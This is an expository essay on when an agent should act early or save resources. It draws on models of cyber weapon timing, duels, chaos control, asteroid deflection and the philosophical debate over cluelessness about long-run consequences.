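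Waiting makes more sense if a few occasions matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev use the example of a die with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the survival chances in the table, the best policy is to act on 16 or more if the unused method lasts well and on 8 or more if it doesn't. It is worth waiting for 32 if an unused method never stops working. If the stakes never vary, as for a thief with stolen card numbers, the agent should act as soon and as often as possible.

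Premise 3 now requires only that the agent can see that today's stakes are high compared with what usually happens. The agent doesn't have to foresee when the decisive moment will come, or even be sure that it has arrived. The resulting policy may still involve spending before T, because a roll of 4 may come up in the first year.

### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four episodes, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The worm relied on four software flaws that were unknown at the time. Fixing any of them might have made it useless, so Axelrod and Iliev judged its persistence to be low. Its designers hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. With low persistence, high stealth and high stakes, the attackers had strong reason to use it quickly, and they apparently did.

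Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but the company cleaned up within four days. The method had little stealth, which is normally a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev suppose that Iran's leaders judged the stakes to be high because they wanted to show that they could respond. They suggest that the Chinese army carried on everyday industrial espionage when little was at stake because it expected its methods either to go out of date soon or to survive use against careless targets.

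They thought the remaining case was a mistake. In 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China could have kept its hold on the market for years if it hadn't cut off exports, so in their view it should have waited for a more important dispute. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, in a trade dispute with the United States, so the first use seems to have weakened its position less than they believed.

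These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Nobody measured the stakes or the survival chances before the decisions, and in the Aramco and espionage cases Axelrod and Iliev inferred them partly from what the governments did. Estimates made after the fact can be adjusted to fit almost any timing.

For a defender, the model implies that a long period without a serious attack is weak evidence that nobody can make one, since an attacker with a durable method would save it. Axelrod and Iliev also expected the growing trade in undisclosed software flaws to make attackers less patient, because the more people look for a flaw, the sooner someone else will find it and the software's owner will repair it.

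### Knowing the odds in advance

The duel model assumes that both players know exactly how their own accuracy and their opponent's will improve. Suppose that Alice's accuracy is really *t*² but she believes that it is *t*, like Bob's. She fires at *t* = ½, hits only a quarter of the time and otherwise loses. If she had known her true accuracy, she would have waited until *t* = 0.62 and won 38% of the time. In *Learning Optimal Strategies in a Duel Game* (2024), players who don't know all the hit probabilities estimate them by playing many times. The tram campaigner has only one vote to fight, so she would have to base her estimates on other campaigns.

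She may not even know whether she has a rival. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* is about a contest in which one side sees its opponent from the start, while the other must detect its opponent before it can aim. Saito and Dohi mention duels in which neither player knows whether the other's gun is loaded. An agent facing this kind of uncertainty can't conclude from a quiet period that premise 5 is safe.

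Axelrod's agent needs to know how often each level of stakes occurs, and overestimating the stakes can be much worse than underestimating them. With the ordinary die and a method that survives a year of disuse 90% of the time, the agent acts on stakes of 4 or more. If every payoff is twice as large as the agent believes, it acts too readily and loses about 7% of the value it could have had. If every payoff is half as large as it believes, the stakes never rise above 3, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

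In the duel model, the opponents respond to each other, but the prize is always the same. Axelrod's model lets the prize vary, but the target doesn't choose when to strike back, and each year's stakes are independent of the last. Axelrod and Iliev recommended extending their model to two sides that can attack each other, and warned that over short periods the stakes may depend on what has just happened. A campaign with a fixed polling day and an active rival has features of both problems, so neither the duellists' firing times nor the die thresholds apply to it directly.

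## How the power of a small action changes with time

Premise 4 of the waiting argument is that the agent's savings will be enough to settle the outcome at the decisive moment. That depends on how much needs changing by then. In an unstable system, small differences grow, so an early push has a larger effect than the same push made later. But any error in the agent's estimate of the system's state grows in the same way, which makes an early push harder to aim.

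### A pinball between three disks

In 2023 Heninger worked through a simple case for AI Impacts. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm. The player launches the ball and wants it to stay between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose that two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

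2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by five or more. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. A more careful launch wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain when its position is more certain.

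AI Impacts concluded that no intelligence could predict a pinball game for more than 12 bounces, and that an agent who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. But professionals get high scores, according to the same article, by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that brings it back to the flippers, and avoiding the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

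### Predicting the ball and controlling it

Critics replied that this description undermines the conclusion. If people can score highly by keeping the ball out of the chaotic region, then being unable to predict its path there doesn't limit how well they can play. An agent who can choose between a chaotic route and a reliable one only has to understand the reliable one.

The critics also argued that fast feedback can replace long-range prediction. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. Suppose the player can measure the ball's position to within 0.01 mm at every bounce and then nudge it. The error grows to 0.05 mm by the next bounce, where she corrects it with a nudge of about that size. She could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. If she could act only at every fourth bounce, each nudge would have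 to be about 6 mm. One of the critics' examples is a fusion reactor, where fast control systems hold in place a hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

But the player still has to know where the ball is to know whether to nudge it left or right. Boccaletti (2000), in a review of ways to control chaos, notes that pushing a system without regard to its current state can make its motion regular, but that the operator generally can't choose which regular motion results. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics, uses the term "optimistic fallacy" for the belief that chaos theory shows people how to engineer butterfly effects. A small effort sometimes has a large intended result, but chaos gives no reason to expect one. He also rejects the opposite belief that the world is simply unpredictable.

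The critics are right about pinball, but feedback only works if the effect of one push is visible before the next is due. The tram campaigner cannot use feedback for the early advertisements because their effects are not visible in time.

### The cheapest time to push

Now suppose the player may touch the ball only once. She knows its position to within 0.01 mm, expects it to pass 2 cm from a target, and wants it to hit the target. The displacement caused by her push grows fivefold at each bounce, and so does the error in her estimate of the ball's position.

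| Bounces before the target | Push needed to shift the ball 2 cm | Error in its predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 mm | 0.01 mm |
| 1 | 4 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 2 | 0.8 mm | 0.25 mm |
| 3 | 0.16 mm | 1.25 mm |
| 4 | 0.032 mm | 6.25 mm |
| 5 | 0.0064 mm | 31.25 mm |

Five bounces ahead, the prediction error is larger than the shift she wants, so she can't tell which side of the target the ball will pass, and her push may make the miss worse. Four bounces ahead, a push of about 0.03 mm is enough, compared with 4 mm one bounce ahead. She can use the smallest push by acting as early as prediction allows, rather than at the last moment.

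In general, let *D* be the shift she wants, *e* her measurement error and *k* the growth at each bounce. Acting *n* bounces ahead takes a push of *D*/*k*ⁿ and leaves a final error of *ek*ⁿ. The product of the push and the error is always *De*, so acting early enough to make the push five times smaller makes the error five times larger. At the predictability horizon, where the final error equals *D*, the push equals *e*. A single push smaller than her measurement error is therefore useless to her. If she measured the position five times more accurately, she could act one bounce earlier with a push one-fifth the size.

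She may want to act a little later than that if the result has to be exact. Suppose the ball must pass within 5 mm of the target and her errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviations in the last column. A push four bounces ahead then succeeds 58% of the time. A push three bounces ahead is almost certain to succeed and still needs to be only 0.16 mm.

If she can move the ball by 1 mm, she can reach the target by acting two bounces before the end, but not one. Premise 4 therefore holds at the earlier moment but not the later one. The decisive moment comes two to four bounces before the end. She is right to wait until then, because any earlier she couldn't predict where a push would send the ball, but she would lose the game if she waited longer.

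In a stable system, by contrast, a push has less effect the earlier it is made. If disturbances halve at each step, she has to push the ball 320 mm four steps ahead to shift it 20 mm at the end, so she can use the smallest push by waiting until the last moment. Advertising that voters soon forget likewise has more effect close to the election. An opponent can also stop a push from growing. If the opponent corrected 80% of every deviation after each bounce, a push that would otherwise grow fivefold would stay the same size, and with any more correction it would fade.

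The campaigner's reserve can close a gap of 20,000 votes in the last month, which is enough if her gap stays at 15,000. But suppose the gap widens by a fixed percentage each year because people like to back the winning side. At 6% a year it reaches about 20,070 after five years, slightly more than she can close, and at 10% it reaches about 24,160.

### Waiting for the system to come near

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) shows how an agent with very little strength can sometimes wait to act until a chaotic system comes close to where the agent wants it. Such a system passes near many repeating paths. It would follow any of these forever if it started exactly on the path, but the slightest disturbance makes it leave. In the pinball game, one such path runs straight back and forth between two disks.

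The operator picks the repeating path that gives the best performance and waits until the system happens to come near it. Close to the path, deviations grow in one direction and shrink in another. The operator makes a small adjustment that cancels the growing part, and the system then moves closer to the path by itself. At each pass, the operator measures the system again and makes another adjustment if necessary. If the adjustment needed exceeds a limit *p*, the operator waits.

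A weaker operator has to wait longer. The average wait is proportional to 1/*p*ᶜ, where

*c* = 1 + ln(*u*) / (2 ln(1/*s*)),

and *u* and *s* are the factors by which deviations grow and shrink at each pass. In their example, a two-variable system called the Hénon map, *u* is about 1.92 and *s* about 0.16, so *c* is about 1.18. An operator with a tenth of the strength therefore waits about 15 times as long. Ott and colleagues simulated 128 random starting points for each of many limits, and the average waits followed the formula fairly well. Long waits have an exponential distribution, so having waited a long time is no sign that the moment is near.

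Random disturbances do no harm if they stay below a certain size. An occasional larger one can throw the system off the chosen path, and the operator must then wait for the system to return. If this happens often, the method is ineffective.

Researchers have since used the method on mechanical devices, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions, according to Ott's 2006 encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos*. Boccaletti adds that the operator can use it without a full model of the system, as long as they know where the chosen path is, how deviations behave near it and how the path moves when they adjust the control.

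Like the owner of Axelrod's secret weapon, the operator only has to recognise the right moment, and then needs very little force. But this requires a system that keeps returning to the same places. A ball that has escaped from the disks doesn't return, and a campaigner with one vote to fight can't count on a second chance. The operator also has to keep making small corrections afterwards, so it would be a mistake to use up all their resources at the first intervention.

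### Steering towards a target

Pushing a system while it is still far from its target can shorten the wait. Shinbrot and colleagues described this method, called *targeting*, in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990). The operator makes one small, carefully chosen push, and the system's instability magnifies it until the system reaches the target. The method still worked with a little noise or small errors in the model.

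Targeting can be much faster than waiting because the effect of a small push can grow exponentially. In a rough calculation where deviations double at each step, a push of size *p* grows to size *S* in ln(*S*/*p*)/ln(2) steps. An operator with a tenth of the strength therefore needs only 3.3 extra steps, whereas waiting for the Hénon map to come near took 15 times as long. In one simulation of two hinged rods given regular kicks, researchers steered the rods between chosen states in as few as 12 kicks on average. Without targeting, this typically took 10,000 kicks or more.

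The extra speed requires more knowledge. An operator who waits only has to understand what happens near the chosen path, but one who pushes from far away has to predict the whole route to it. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, reported the first laboratory demonstration of such steering.

Space navigators have the knowledge this takes. In 1982 NASA wanted to send a spacecraft to a comet that would arrive in mid-1985, but a new launch would have been expensive. It already had a probe in space from another mission, with a little fuel left. As Ott recounts, engineers found a complicated route on which most of the change in the probe's course came from the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. On its last pass close to the Moon, the probe was flung toward the comet. If NASA had saved the fuel until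 the comet was near, the probe could not have reached it.

### Control experiments with simulated weather

The methods above assume that the operator can measure the system well. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested control with imperfect measurements. They used Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963, whose path loops around one side of a butterfly-shaped figure and then crosses to the other at irregular times. They tried to keep the path on one side.

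One run of the model stood for nature. The controller received only noisy observations of it every eight steps and used them to make three forecasts. If any forecast crossed to the other side, the controller gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that didn't. Pushes in random directions didn't work.

When an agent is weak, frequent measurements can't fully make up for short forecasts. The controller took new measurements about nine times per loop, which lasts about 75 steps, but control rarely succeeded when the forecasts covered less than two and a half loops. Crossing from one side to the other takes about 2.3 loops on average, so a shorter forecast may give too little warning for a weak push to work.

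With forecasts four loops long, the share of 40 runs that stayed on one side depended on the size of each push.

| Size of each push | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

The controller's typical error about the state of nature was 0.32, and pushes a tenth of that size were enough. This is consistent with the limit on a single push in the pinball example, because the controller pushed many times and measured again between pushes. Seven pushes of 0.05 in the same direction add up to 0.35, about the size of the error.

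Miyoshi and Sun also looked at the rounds of pushes that failed to prevent a predicted crossing. When the pushes were small, leaving out these apparent failures made control much less successful, because their effects accumulated. Control improved with large pushes when both the failures and the responses to false alarms were left out. An agent who judged each small push by its immediate result might therefore give up a policy that was working.

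Later studies used more complicated models. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger model, even though only part of it was observed. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a simulated tropical cyclone. It criticised earlier studies of storm control for comparing a modified storm with an unmodified one as if forecasters could predict both perfectly.

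Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and then removed some water vapour from the air near the sea surface, a form of receding-horizon control. The most useful places to act were about 250 km from the storm's centre, near strong thunderstorms. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that confined the changes to the fewest places. The effect also took longer to appear when the changes were more restricted.

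The area that needed changing at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the controller had to cut evaporation there by roughly 25–50% and keep moving the location. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real storm. They tested one idealised storm, used the same model to simulate the storm and to forecast it, and left the overall success rate for later work. Aircraft began seeding real hurricanes with silver iodide in 1961, but a project that ran until 1981 failed to confirm that this weakened them.

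### Deflecting an asteroid

An asteroid on its way to Earth also needs a smaller push if people act earlier, but the advantage grows much more slowly than in pinball. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel changes how long it takes to go round the Sun. If it increases a speed *v* by a small amount *w*, each orbit takes longer by a fraction 3*w*/*v*, so after a time *t* the asteroid is about

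3*wt*

behind where it would have been. To miss Earth by moving one Earth radius, about 6,400 km, it needs the following change in speed. (These are rough figures for a nearly circular orbit, and they ignore Earth's gravity.)

| Time before impact | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7 cm per second |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm per second |
| 10 years | 0.7 cm per second |
| 20 years | 0.3 cm per second |

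Suppose a 500 kg spacecraft hits an asteroid at 6 km per second, and the asteroid is 60 metres wide with a density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre. The impact changes the asteroid's speed by about 1 cm per second, which is enough to make it miss Earth if the impact happens six or seven years ahead. With only one year left, it would take six or seven such spacecraft. A single spacecraft held back until then would not be enough, however accurate the forecast had become.

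A different problem with acting too early is that the threat may disappear, as it did with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers discovered it at the end of December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations space office on 29 January 2025, two days after the estimated chance of an Earth impact passed 1% (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that the estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1% before new observations ruled it out. By June 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon instead.

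The estimated chance of an impact can rise even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose its possible positions are spread evenly along a line 1.27 million km long that passes through Earth. Earth is about 12,700 km wide and covers 1% of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If later observations show that Earth is off the line, the chance falls to zero.

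At 3.1%, a push of one Earth radius would be almost useless. It would move the whole line by 6,400 km, but Earth would still cover 3.1% of it, and the push would be as likely to cause an impact as to prevent one. If Earth were in the middle of the line, people would have to move the asteroid more than 200,000 km to be sure of a miss, over 30 times as far as they would need to if they knew it was heading for Earth's centre.

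Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe asteroid 2024 YR4 again. Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might see it sooner, and they observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that they had only two narrow opportunities that month, when the faint asteroid would pass in front of stars whose positions were very well known. The measurements showed that it would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) says that these measurements rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

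The same study reports that the asteroid passes near the Earth and Moon roughly every four years. A close pass can magnify small differences, as a bounce does in pinball, so a push before one may change the asteroid's path far more than a push after it. Close passes also magnify errors in the predicted orbit.

Suppose the asteroid 2024 YR4 had still had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth when it faded from view in the spring of 2025. Waiting for the Webb observations would have made the push needed to deflect it just over a tenth larger. Waiting until 2028 would have made the push at least one and a half times as large.

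## Why a weak forecast can be enough to choose between actions

Premise 1 of the argument for waiting is that no early forecast ranks the available actions better than chance. Someone whose forecasts are even slightly better than chance gains by following them, and if enough is at stake early, she can gain more by acting then than a much better forecaster would gain by acting later. The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether forecasts about the distant future are slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

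### What a forecast adds to a coin toss

Suppose the campaigner has to choose between two posters that cost the same and look equally good. Let *D* be the number of votes the first would gain minus the number the second would gain. As far as she knows, *D* follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, the *spread*. A consultant gives her a score *F*, which is positive when he prefers the first poster. His scores also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

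*Forecast skill*, written *r*, is the correlation between what a forecast says an action will do and what it does. Here it is the correlation between *F* and *D*. If the two vary together in the standard bell-curve way, then after hearing the score she should expect a difference of

E[*D* | *F*] = *rsF*.

A coin toss would give her, on average, the midpoint between the two posters. The better poster is half of *D* above that midpoint, and the worse one is half of *D* below it. By choosing the one the consultant prefers, she therefore expects to gain half of *rsF*, ignoring the sign of *F*. The average size of *F* without its sign is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so her average gain over a coin toss is

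½ × 0.80 × *rs* = 0.40 *rs*.

The gain is small when *r* is small, but as long as the posters differ, it is zero only when *r* is zero. If the spread is 100 votes and the consultant's skill is 0.1, following his advice is worth 4 votes, although he picks the better poster only 53% of the time.

The same formula applies if one of the two options is to do nothing. *D* is then the net value of acting, and someone who acts only when the score is positive gains 0.40 *rs* compared with someone who never acts. More options increase the gain. With ten posters that differ by as much as the first two did, choosing the one with the highest score gains about 1.09 *rs*, or 2.7 times as much as with two.

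She could easily miss an average gain of 4 votes, because in a single choice the poster she picks typically turns out about 50 votes better or worse than the midpoint. After 100 separate choices like this, she has a 79% chance of being ahead overall, and after 400 she has a 95% chance.

### A poor forecast now or a good one later

Suppose an agent can act only once, either early or late, and an action chosen at random would do no good on average at either time. Early on, forecasts are poor but actions differ greatly in what they achieve. By the time forecasts are good, little is left to change, as can happen when leverage falls over time.

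| When the agent acts | Skill | Spread | How often it picks the better action | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.1 | 100 | 53% | 4.0 |
| Later | 0.9 | 10 | 86% | 3.6 |

Acting now is better, even though the early forecast is hardly more reliable than a coin toss, because only the product of skill and spread matters, and that product is 10 now and 9 later. Any skill above 0.09 in the early forecast would justify acting at once.

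Fairly small changes to these figures make waiting better.

| Change | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The early skill is 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| The early spread is 50 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| The later spread is 20 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| The agent's savings buy half as much again later | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Waiting works well for the tram campaigner. In the first year, spending £1,000 moves the gap by 500 votes either way, while in the last month it reliably closes the gap by 200. If a forecast says that a slogan will help, and such forecasts are right a fraction *p* of the time, spending £1,000 on the slogan gains 500(2*p* − 1) votes on average. This is more than 200 only if *p* is above 70%. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is good enough to choose between two slogans, but not to justify spending before the last month if she wants to gain as many votes as possible.

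So critics can refute premise 1 by showing that even a little forecasting skill exists, but this doesn't refute the advice to wait. To refute that advice, they have to show that early skill multiplied by early spread is larger than what the saved resources would achieve later, or that one of the other premises is false.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Every action also has effects that no forecaster takes into account. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that these effects are a serious problem for *consequentialism*, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his argument. Many actions affect, directly or indirectly, which people are born. Those people affect who is born after them, and so on through history, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part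 of the total. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we have almost no idea whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we do know he acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Lenman wasn't arguing for delay. But if we have no idea what the total effects of our actions are, forecasts of the visible effects may seem useless to someone who cares about the total.

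*Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, first rejects two easy answers to this worry. One is that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. But if you stop to help an elderly woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and everything those children do is then partly a result of your stopping. The other is that the unforeseen effects cancel out, but they do so only partly. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total is typically about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

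Greaves therefore accepts that we can hardly ever be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another. But she denies that this should affect our choices. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they don't affect which action has the higher expected value. Greaves calls such cases *simple* cluelessness.

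The formula for the value of a forecast leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the posters also have unforeseen effects with a spread of 10,000, unrelated to the consultant's scores. The total spread, *s*, rises from 100 to about 10,000, and his skill at predicting the total, *r*, falls from 0.1 to about 0.001. But *rs* is still 10, so his advice is still worth 4.0. A very low correlation with the total outcome therefore doesn't show that a forecast is worthless.

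Other philosophers have answered Lenman in similar ways. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have reason to follow strategies based on them. Material on MIT OpenCourseWare adds that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that high stakes we can't see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

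Lenman objects to giving the mirror-image stories equal probability because this relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes the chance of red one half, or into ten colours, which makes it one in ten. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Statisticians who analyse medical trials rely on some version of it when they start from a neutral assumption about whether a drug works. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions in general, but thinks indifference is clearly reasonable for the mirror-image stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues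 that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

### When a forecast may point the wrong way

Greaves thinks a more serious problem arises when we have some reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this *complex* cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through its effect on birth rates, and there are serious arguments about whether a larger population is good or bad. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may do less to provide them. Neither argument has a matching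 opposite argument that would cancel it.

The unforeseen effects may instead be related to the forecast. If saving more children tends to do more long-run harm, a ranking by lives saved could be negatively correlated with total value. The formula still holds when *r* is negative, but choosing by the ranking then produces a loss instead of a gain.

Suppose that an adviser's skill, *r*, could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.2, and that the spread is 100. The gain from following the advice instead of tossing a coin is then between −4.0 and 8.0, so the advice could be better or worse than a coin toss. If *r* is instead between 0.02 and 0.2, the gain is between 0.8 and 8.0, and following the advice is better than a coin toss wherever *r* falls in that range.

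How the agent should use the range depends on where it comes from. Suppose she has checked about 180 of the adviser's past forecasts of the same kind and found a correlation of 0.05. By the usual statistical margin of two standard errors, his true skill lies between about −0.1 and 0.2. Values near the middle fit the record better than values near the ends, so she can reasonably use 0.05 and expect to gain 2.0. But if she has no record, and the range only reflects arguments that point in different directions, she has no reason to favour the middle. Greaves thinks no plausible principle of indifference applies in that case.

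Philosophers often represent such a state of mind by a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. According to the *maximality rule*, an agent may choose any option unless some other option is better on every estimate in the set. The agent in the example may then follow the advice, ignore it or do the opposite. In 2021 Andreas Mogensen argued that this is awkward for *effective altruists*, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. If they care about the long run and admit how little they know about it, the rule doesn't seem to support many of their rankings of causes.

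Greaves compares this rule with two others. A stricter one permits an option only if no estimate ranks another option above it. That rule would leave the agent with no permissible choice. Under a third rule, when the estimates disagree, it can be indeterminate whether an option is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine involves the same kind of conflicting arguments, and most people make those choices without much distress. Perhaps effective altruists worry too much about these conflicts, or their discomfort has some other cause.

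Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further in a series of essays about *unawareness*, our inability to think of many of the possible outcomes. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives two reasons why unawareness makes strategies hard to compare. First, we discover new possibilities in a biased way, so we don't know how the outcomes we have missed differ from those we have thought of. For instance, someone who is eager to act may think more readily of reasons for acting. Second, the outcomes we have thought of are too vague to value precisely. "AI takes over" could mean that humans keep 1% of the reachable universe or that they keep nothing.

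DiGiovanni holds that one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable probability distribution. His example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. He supposes that estimates of its effect on the chance of an AI takeover range from a 2-percentage-point decrease to a 1-point increase, since the research might make companies complacent. The research therefore looks good on some estimates and bad on others. He says he made up the numbers, so the example illustrates how a comparison can fail but isn't evidence that the real range includes zero. His summary of the argument, *Cluelessness*, concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total consequences.

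A small bonus doesn't resolve such a comparison. If following the advice came with a bonus of 1, its value compared with a coin toss would range from −3.0 to 9.0, and the agent still couldn't tell which was better. An agent who thought the two options exactly equal would follow the advice to get the bonus.

DiGiovanni limits his claim to people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. He accepts that our estimates can be precise enough to guide our choices for ordinary local goals. His argument therefore can't be used to defend premise 1 by a campaigner who only wants to win a vote on a tram line, though it might be by a philanthropist who cares about the whole future.

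### Settling on one number

One reply is that a rational agent should always settle on a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this view in 2010 with a pair of bets. You lose $10 on the first bet if it rains tomorrow and win $15 if it doesn't. The second bet reverses these payoffs, so someone who takes both is certain to win $5. Suppose you will say only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. The first bet is worth taking if the chance is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. Each bet is therefore good on some of your estimates and bad on others, so the maximality rule lets you refuse them one after the other and give up a certain $5.

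Elga also rejected the answer that you should refuse the first bet only if you plan to accept the second, because refusing the first doesn't change what the second can pay you. A defender of imprecise probabilities can still reply that the rule allows the mistake of refusing both bets but doesn't require it, since the rule also permits you to take both, which is better than refusing both on every estimate.

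If Elga is right, an agent who was unsure whether *r* was positive or negative would have to choose a number, but his argument doesn't determine which one. If she chooses 0.05, she should follow the forecast, while someone else with the same evidence could choose −0.02 and do the opposite. Greaves thinks this view may be correct, in which case cases of cluelessness would not be special. Others think the problem remains even with single probabilities. In *Simplifying Cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) outlines a formal treatment that doesn't rely on imprecise probabilities, and argues that the standard tools of decision theory still can't handle something real and important about these choices.

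Another approach is to treat one option as better than another to some degree. Magnus Vinding proposes this in an essay that shared second place in a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The competition, on cluelessness, attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). One of Vinding's suggested measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A score above 1 means the ranges don't overlap. Following the advice has a range from −4.0 to 8.0, so it scores 2/6, or 0.33, against a coin toss, because the midpoints differ by 2 and the half-widths add up to 6.

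A low score like this could give the agent a weak reason to follow the advice, but the score depends on where the range ends. If the lowest plausible skill were −0.2 instead of −0.1, the score would be zero. One judge objected in *Results* that the boundaries of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, so we may not even be able to say that one option is better to a particular degree.

### Effects that fade at a steady rate

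In 2023 the philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled how much distant effects should matter when it gets harder to make a predictable difference to the future the further ahead one looks. Suppose that an action increases the chance of some lasting good state by *p*, and that this state is worth *v* a year. Each year there is also a chance *k* of an outside event, such as a war, after which the world will be the same whatever the agent did. In a simple version of the model, the expected value of the action is

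*pv* + *pv*(1 − *k*) + *pv*(1 − *k*)² + … = *pv*/*k*.

If *k* is 1% a year, the action is worth 100 times its first-year effect, and 37% of that value comes after the first century. If *k* is 10%, it is worth ten times its first-year effect, and almost none of that value comes after the first century.

In Greaves's example, the actual effects of helping someone across a road may keep spreading forever. This is consistent with Tarsney's model, because only the part of the difference that the agent could have expected fades, and only that part affects the expected value.

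Doubt about side effects can also matter less when those effects fade. Suppose a health programme has a reliable benefit of 300, and side effects worth anywhere from −20 to 20 in the first year. If the side effects fade by 10% a year, their total is between −200 and 200, so the programme is worth having on every estimate. If they fade by only 5% a year, their total could be as low as −400, and the agent can't tell whether the programme does more good than harm.

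Tarsney also considered a civilisation that expands through space, so that the yearly value at stake grows with the cube of time. The total is then roughly proportional to 1/*k*⁴, so halving *k* makes it about 16 times as large. He concluded that the case for focusing on the distant future looked strong if people simply maximise expected value. But on some views of the world, most of that value comes from very small chances of enormous benefits, and some people are unwilling to base decisions on such small chances.

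The model is a good answer to the claim that the distant future is too unpredictable to matter. But the agent can't use it to determine whether *p* is positive or negative, which is what complex cluelessness puts in doubt. DiGiovanni's example of AI research also concerns outcomes that could become permanent within a few years, so the effects of that research might not fade at all.

### Whether cluelessness favours waiting

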